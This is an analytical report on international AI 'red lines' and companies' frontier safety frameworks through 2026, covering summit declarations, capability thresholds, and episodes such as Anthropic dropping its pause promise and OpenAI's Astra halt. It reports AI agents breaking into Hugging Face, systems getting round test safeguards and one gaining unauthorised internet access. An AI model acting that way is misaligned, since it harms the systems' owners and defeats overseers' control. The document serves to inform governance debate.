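The other limit that states adopted is much narrower, but it does concern mass death. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither Biden nor Xi gave up anything he was known to want, which helps explain why they could agree on this when they agreed on little else.

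The sentence is a use red line that is fairly clear about the decision itself but less clear about what leads up to it. An AI system might judge from radar data that missiles are coming and recommend a response to an officer who has a few minutes to check it. A human would still decide, but might have little basis for disagreeing. The two presidents also did not set up a way to verify compliance, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its command systems.

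Trump and Xi do not appear to have renewed the understanding. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits and scheduled a further exchange for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Xi said that AI development should always be "under human control". This is the general principle behind the Lima sentence, without its one specific application.

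Neither government has publicly withdrawn from the understanding between Biden and Xi, so it counts as kept for now. In November 2026 António Guterres told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, and called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", Xinhua reported. He was asking for more than Biden and Xi had agreed, because command and communications include the warnings and advice that reach a president before any decision.

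### Before the break-in

Official agendas on AI were still broadening in the first half of 2026. Macron hosted the G7 at Évian in June and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for children. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' other talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

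The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The organisers split the agenda into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights together with human oversight.

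The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for anyone who wants governments to guard against catastrophic risk, but understandable, since a country with few computers and no testing institute has little say over what a model in California can do.

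Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also proposed a pledge on children's safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The closest he came to a prohibition was a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons. Some experts at a Brookings forum later that month found the Geneva talks abstract.

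The clearest example of other topics outnumbering AI's dangers is the statement the chair issued after China's annual AI conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) prints all 15 numbered points. Four deal with dangerous uses or behaviour of AI: security risks in general, threats to critical infrastructure, the boundaries of AI agents, and misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The other 11 include innovation, open source, electricity, trade rules and cultural diversity. The chair did write that AI must always remain "under human control", but put this at the end of the seventh point, after tiered management and emergency response.

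Twenty-nine countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. If staff and money keep a subject on the agenda better than wording does, the new organisation will do more for access to AI than the chair's half-sentence will do for human control.

### A call for control

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and by September leaders were using different language. On the 16th, Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He added that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

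Five days later, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At launch it had 22 signatories, most of them presidents and prime ministers, from 20 countries, including Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and the European Commission. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders had not signed. The appeal stayed open to others, and the next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

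The leaders began with recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". To that end they made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access.
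2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to evaluate models.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The text is remarkably focused for one from so many governments. They mention access to AI's benefits only briefly and leave out children, jobs and culture. But "human control" is still only a principle, and the leaders did not say whether, for example, a company would violate it by letting agents run its research overnight.

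The third request partly revives the Seoul ministers' plan, because it assumes that somebody will set capability thresholds. The leaders did not say where the thresholds should lie or promise to propose any by a certain date. The only duty they gave states was to meet once a model had crossed one, which is modest but more than the scientists in Beijing provided for.

The leaders could have chosen a sharper limit. A week earlier, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. Brakel (2026) repeated that demand in *We must pressure AI companies*, his reply to the leaders on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The leaders had welcomed other recent initiatives in general terms but had not taken up Türk's request. They may have thought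 it unworkable or expected it to attract too few signatures.

In his UN speech that week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Two days later, he discussed AI with Xi in Washington.

### Paris again, Bridgetown and Manchester

On 9 November Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, on AI safety and security. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, lists nine states and nine companies, including Britain, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, allAfrica reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing, and that China, Google and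 Meta did not sign.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, especially loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The statement from Macron's summit in February 2025 had mentioned none of these dangers.

Developers made the most concrete promise, committing to mechanisms that can shut down the models "within their control", even during training and internal use. This resembles the Global Call's example about systems that people cannot switch off, but it commits developers to installing a safeguard without forbidding them to run a model that lacks one. It also leaves out copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. The signatories acknowledged that users can remove safeguards from open models but did not say what should happen then.

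CeSIA, the group behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The signatories cite the companies' safety commitments from Seoul as a basis for their own but do not mention what the ministers promised at the same summit. After 21 months, the general concern about catastrophe had returned to Paris without the ministers' plan for thresholds.

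France also hosted a separate declaration on children that week, which dozens of countries signed, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Putting child safety in its own document seems to have worked, since the frontier declaration stayed on frontier risks. Less encouragingly, only nine states had signed the frontier declaration on the day. The National also reports that the forum was told children must "never" be exposed to untested AI models, which is closer to a red line than anything in the frontier declaration.

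Two weeks after the Paris meeting, in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked for a framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation, and help for every country to put these into practice, according to allAfrica. The summit's participants also called for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries and for regional pools of computing power, Xinhua reported, so catastrophic risk again shared the agenda with access to AI.

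Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale. A small state could write this condition into a purchasing contract without waiting for a treaty. The switch would protect Barbados from a service it had bought, but not from a system running elsewhere.

Britain's proposal came a week later. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) had reported the plan in outline after the Paris meeting. Burnham's office headed the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and the line is that humans must always remain in control of AI. The proposed contents are human oversight, disclosure of risks and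 incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which is a prohibition.

| Initiative in 2026 | Most specific wording on catastrophic risk | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue, July | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Principle |
| Shanghai chair's statement, July | AI always under human control | Principle |
| Leaders' call, September | AI under human control, and meetings when thresholds are crossed | Principle and procedure |
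| Trump–Xi summit, September | A channel for talks on risks and benefits | Procedure |
| Paris declaration, November | Developers able to shut down models they control | Specific duty |
| Guterres's Bridgetown appeal, November | A framework within a year | Procedure with a deadline |
| Manchester Compact, November | Humans always in control | Principle, so far only proposed |

None of the seven contains a prohibition. Guterres asked for two in his speeches, one on autonomous weapons and one on nuclear decisions made by machines, but he has no power to impose either.

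### Hosts, governments and incidents

Catastrophic risk came back to official texts in 2026 without a red line. A change of host does not fully explain why it had disappeared earlier. Britain had built its summit around safety, while France and India wanted to promote AI, but Macron hosted in February 2025, June 2026 and November 2026, and catastrophic risk was prominent only in November 2026.

The participants had changed, though. G7 leaders work by consensus, so Macron needed Trump's agreement at Évian. In November he could go ahead without an American signature, as Finland and Norway had done in September. Part of the recovery therefore came from governments that already cared about the danger and no longer waited for those that didn't. But the two countries with most of the world's advanced AI signed neither text.

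The incidents of mid-2026 explain the timing better. The leaders opened their September call by mentioning such cases, and the Paris signatories asked for faster reporting of "AI control incidents". Guterres changed his emphasis within ten weeks while holding the same office. But in that time, besides the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would slow down. The September signatories mention both the incidents and warnings from scientists and executives, so it is unclear which moved them more.

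Biological weapons are a useful comparison because no incident drew attention to them that summer. The September leaders did not mention them, and the Paris signatories mentioned them only as the B in "CBRN". In 2024, also without a recent scare, the Seoul ministers had described the danger in a full sentence. Attention now seems to follow whatever has just gone wrong, which is the best argument for establishing a fixed prohibition on biological weapons while governments are still alarmed about AI in general.

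Governments may not stay alarmed for long, and Guterres, who set the one-year deadline, steps down at the end of December 2026. The UN dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its mandate currently covers no session after that. His successor will inherit the deadline and have to remind governments of it, much as the French hosts in 2025 inherited a promise that ministers had made in Seoul.

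## How developers define and measure intolerable risk

Many of the companies that promised risk thresholds at the 2024 Seoul summit went on to propose them, but the ministers who made a similar promise there never did. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

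This comes closer to a red line than anything the ministers agreed to, because it includes a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them and whether its safeguards are good enough to go ahead anyway. The companies agreed to take input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They did not define "severe", and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

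The original sixteen companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. By that December, twelve companies had published one, including ten of the sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. This is a much better record than the ministers', partly because a company can write its own thresholds without getting 27 others to agree.

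### From a threat to a decision

The larger companies use different names for the steps but follow much the same sequence. Help with biological weapons is the best example, because eleven of the twelve frameworks cover it.

A company starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. In one of OpenAI's, terrorists without expert knowledge use AI to make a known pathogen or poison. The company then works out what abilities an AI model would need for this to happen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the smallest set of abilities that would make the harm possible.

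Then the company tests the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes quick automated tests, for which OpenAI sets a warning score in advance, and slower studies, such as laboratory trials and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. The biology tests cover five stages, from forming the idea of an attack to releasing the biological agent. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capability.

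If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can filter out dangerous questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and give sensitive help only to users it has vetted. It also has to protect the model from theft, because a thief could remove the other safeguards.

Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Neither framework lets anyone outside the company veto the decision.

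### One danger in three wordings

The table compares the thresholds at which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) call for strong protection against amateurs. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | OpenAI, "High" level | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "low to medium resourced actors" |
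| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to "significantly help" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with what | The tools available in 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
| To do what | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

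The companies' thresholds describe much the same person, but a model could reach one threshold and not another. If a model helped a graduate make a pathogen but not spread it, the model would meet OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so someone has to estimate how many people would try.

The companies specify who gets the help more precisely than the scientists in Beijing did, and OpenAI and Google also specify a baseline for comparison. None of them has defined how much help is too much. Their terms "meaningful" and "significantly" are standards in Kaplow's sense, as is "substantially" in the Beijing red line on weapons.

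Like other capability thresholds, these do not forbid anything by themselves. A model reaches OpenAI's higher "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This halt is the closest the framework comes to a red line, although OpenAI itself decides when to lift it.

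OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is a sensible precaution. If it compared each model with the one before, none might ever seem to add much risk. But at the decision stage, Google considers what other public models can do, reasoning that one more adds little risk if a similar model with weak safeguards is already available.

OpenAI may likewise lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. It must say so publicly, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Each such decision could be reasonable, but a series of them could still weaken safeguards across the industry, even if no developer changed its thresholds.

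### Why companies measure capability

To limit risk directly, a company would have to estimate the likelihood and size of the harm. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. If one person tries each year, the model adds an expected ten deaths a year. If a hundred people try, it adds 1,000. Laboratory tests can help estimate the chance of success but not the number of people who will try, and past attacks are too rare to estimate it from. Limiting capability is easier, because a company can choose a level in advance and test for it before release.

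But capability is only one part of risk. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds. OpenAI has done part of this by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it does not say what yearly chance of such harm it would accept, which is the kind of number Segerie attributed to nuclear and aviation regulators.

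UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* in February 2025, just before the companies' deadline. The researchers advised companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because data on the risks would remain limited while models kept improving. They recommended comparing each model with a suitable base case, to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and estimating likelihood and severity as far as possible. They also recommended that thresholds include a margin of safety and that companies not set them alone.

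The margin of safety is hard to arrange. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to scaling up a model sixfold, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

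| Company | Earlier list | Later list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (2023) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (2025) |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research (2026) |
| Google | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research (2024) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, stealth and situational awareness (2026) |

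Summit agendas expanded to include jobs, skills and access to AI, but these companies' lists of risks stayed short and mostly covered catastrophic ones. Only Google's item on manipulation clearly fails the test applied above to the Global Call's examples.

OpenAI uses an explicit test to decide which dangers to track, and this kind of test could protect a list of red lines. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

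In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories because it did not meet these criteria. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". The removal kept the list focused on catastrophe, but it also meant OpenAI had fewer tests to run, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

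The entry test also removed some catastrophic dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, where they have no thresholds. It said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, and that its threat models for self-replication were not yet mature. If developers list only the dangers they can measure, they can leave out one like loss of control because nobody understands it well enough to test for it.

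Google made the opposite decision on persuasion. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, did not cover manipulation. Google added it in September 2025, in an update that Google DeepMind (2025) said also sharpened the definitions of its thresholds. To reach the manipulation threshold, a model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google still calls this threshold exploratory. The two companies made their decisions five months apart, and both applied a test of severity to much the same danger.

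Adding manipulation does not seem to have displaced the other dangers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, 12 to the assessment of CBRN weapons, 7 to cyberattacks and around 30 to loss of control, according to its contents list. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, but a communiqué offers no comparable measure.

In April 2026 Google also added lower thresholds, including one for CBRN attacks that would cause "significant but not severe" harm. A framework can therefore broaden by covering smaller harms in a subject it already includes.

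### Did thresholds keep the lists short?

Not all of the twelve companies in METR's comparison limited their frameworks to extreme dangers. Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's includes large-scale discrimination. Neither framework has capability thresholds. Naver's also has none, but it covers only loss of control and misuse. The other nine frameworks have thresholds, and none of them lists discrimination. This suggests that having to name a dangerous capability discourages companies from adding other kinds of harm, although companies that care most about extreme risks may be more likely to write thresholds.

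The effect of authorship is easier to see at OpenAI, which now has two frameworks. It wrote the Preparedness Framework to its own design, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Legislators thus brought back manipulation, which OpenAI had removed, and added loss of control as a general category, which OpenAI's own list lacked.

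OpenAI divided three of these four dangers into tiers of capability. It set no tiers for manipulation, writing that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. Although outsiders could get manipulation into the document, they had no way to supply a test that would stop a release.

The Berkeley researchers, who had no product to release, proposed thresholds in eight categories: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Their list is broader than OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's, though they wanted thresholds as much as the companies did. So the companies' lists are short more because of who wrote them than because they use thresholds. Ministries that adopted capability thresholds would therefore still bring their own subjects to summits.

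Anthropic protects its list of catastrophic risks by dealing with wider legal requirements in separate documents, because it wants the policy to cover only the risks it considers most important. France used the same method when it gave children's safety its own declaration.

### The zone of ambiguity

A short list of dangers is of limited use if nobody can tell when a model has reached a threshold. In explaining its February policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

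Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes.

Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports one that shows the difficulty. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

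On its own this result is reassuring, but only about nine people across the two groups finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered novices, to 2.62, which would mean they more than doubled a novice's chances. Someone deciding whether this was "meaningful" assistance could defend either answer.

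The trial also tested only novices, using models that developers have since replaced. It does not contradict the studies of virology protocols that the London scientists cited, because a person with an excellent protocol can still ruin the cell culture.

### Enough doubt for precautions, not for persuasion

Companies have mostly dealt with the ambiguity by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when they cannot rule it out. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it has taken the same precaution where it could not be sure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold for this reason. A company may therefore strengthen its safeguards once its tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which could be well before the model becomes dangerous. This provides something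 like the margin of safety that the Berkeley researchers wanted, though its size is unknown.

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could take its evidence to governments and other developers and persuade them to act too. But its case was weak, because it could show only that its tests no longer proved its models safe. That uncertainty can be enough for a company to pay for its own safeguards, but a government asked to impose costs on a whole industry, or a competitor asked to slow down, will want evidence that the danger is real.

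This uncertainty removes much of a threshold's value for keeping a risk on the agenda. Officials would have to respond to a clear crossing, but they can easily put off a response when a developer says only "we cannot rule it out." Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments similarly did too little when they did not know where the threshold was.

Better tests might not have been enough, because Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness, and warned that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards more dangerous models would need. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

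A company can also reduce the ambiguity by rewriting a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

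Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and the new wording is easier to picture. But the threshold has probably risen, because a model could give such a team a lot of help without replacing the specialist. Outsiders can check changes in the wording because Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most new versions with the old ones.

### Hacking and automated research

Hacking is easier to measure than biology, because a tester can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. The announcement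 may have influenced the leaders' call for control three weeks later, which proposed meetings when models cross such thresholds.

Even good tests depend on a company's judgment about when to use them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI paused some training and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

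Recursive self-improvement has no obvious natural limit, so each company has had to decide whether to set a numerical threshold and, if so, where. Anthropic's threshold is met if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles a year's gain. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two years of progress into one would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

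OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI system that is a sufficiently capable researcher or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. One of Google's two thresholds is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number given. The other is AI that could do the work of any of Google's teams improving AI. A doubling of the pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold, fall well short of OpenAI's, and be open to argument under Google's.

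Measures of speed also give late warning. OpenAI calls its own a "lagging indicator" because the company would need to observe several months of very fast progress to be sure. Anthropic can act on an observed or expected doubling, but acting on an expected one depends on a forecast. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it was then using, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked.

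OpenAI has since proposed that developers share their thresholds. Under the plan in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed threshold. The company has left the first threshold open, but one measure it suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers could agree on a perplexity score far more easily than on "meaningful assistance", but the score would not show whether a model could help anyone make a weapon.

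## Whether developers' lines held under pressure

Developers' promises about their own models met their first serious tests in 2026. In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if required safeguards were not ready. That same week it refused to give up two limits on how the American military could use its models. In August OpenAI found that an upcoming model might have reached the level at which the company's own framework called for a halt.

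### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and ended it in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. The table is based on their comparison and on Anthropic's notes about version 3.1, which followed in April.

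| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable | No commitment, though Anthropic says it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Start with strong safeguards and lower them if necessary | Start with weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
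| Protecting models from theft by states | Required of Anthropic at a higher level of capability | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that automates research | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |

The new wording on stopping adds nothing, since any company can already choose when to pause, a choice the old wording limited.

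Anthropic blamed ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Protecting a model from the world's best-equipped hackers would take a level of security that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

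The company also argued that a careful developer could do harm by pausing while careless ones continue, because the careless ones would take the lead and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy as warning that this could produce "a world that is less safe".

Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. The tests for biological weapons risk are so ambiguous that a company can nearly always argue that its model is still just below the line. Very strict penalties can therefore lead companies to assess their models less honestly.

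### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had made its commitment sound more binding than it was. The text supports them only partly, because the old policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while urging the American government to regulate.

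The promise had therefore been conditional on rivals' behavior for 16 months before Anthropic removed it. But as Williams and Freund note, many people thought it was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. It is fair to say the company broke the promise it let people believe it had made, but the charge is weaker when judged against what it had written. The episode also shows a limit to the idea that deletions get noticed. Everyone could see the main promise go in 2026, but a reader who checked only that promise in 2024 would have missed the footnote that had already weakened it.

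Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which meant falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third. They had never thought a pause likely, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

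Anthropic has turned mostly to transparency instead. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". Williams and Freund value both, but say that the company is still largely assessing itself. They also doubt that a report can replace a pause as an alarm. A developer that publishes a document concluding that the risk is unacceptable, but releases the model anyway, probably attracts less attention than one that stops work on a valuable model.

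Anthropic's handling of the research threshold is harder to defend than the rest. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the risk was acceptable. Two weeks after ruling, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this level, it abolished the threshold and kept only the next one up, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and the new risk reports continue that work. But it dropped the duty to show that the risk was acceptable just as its models were approaching the old threshold.

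Later versions fixed a little of this. Version 3.2, from April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. No version up to May restored the promise to pause.

Anthropic's rewritten policy still deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk, and the company arguably publishes more about the subject than before. But the rewrite removed the point at which Anthropic had said it would have to stop.

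### Astra and the halt

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would still "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real-world systems, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

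The framework described safeguards for the High level but not for the Critical level above it. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but did not manage to. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, it was still promising to revise the framework.

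| Date in 2026 | What happened | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Research runs of the best models stop if they can execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and some training stops for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Astra work that falls short of new security controls stops |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes the two-week pause | The largest planned training run stays on hold |
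| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | A large training run restarts, while some smaller ones stay on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Release can go ahead, with limits on who gets the advanced hacking abilities |
| 20 September | A research model has gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models stop until 1 October |

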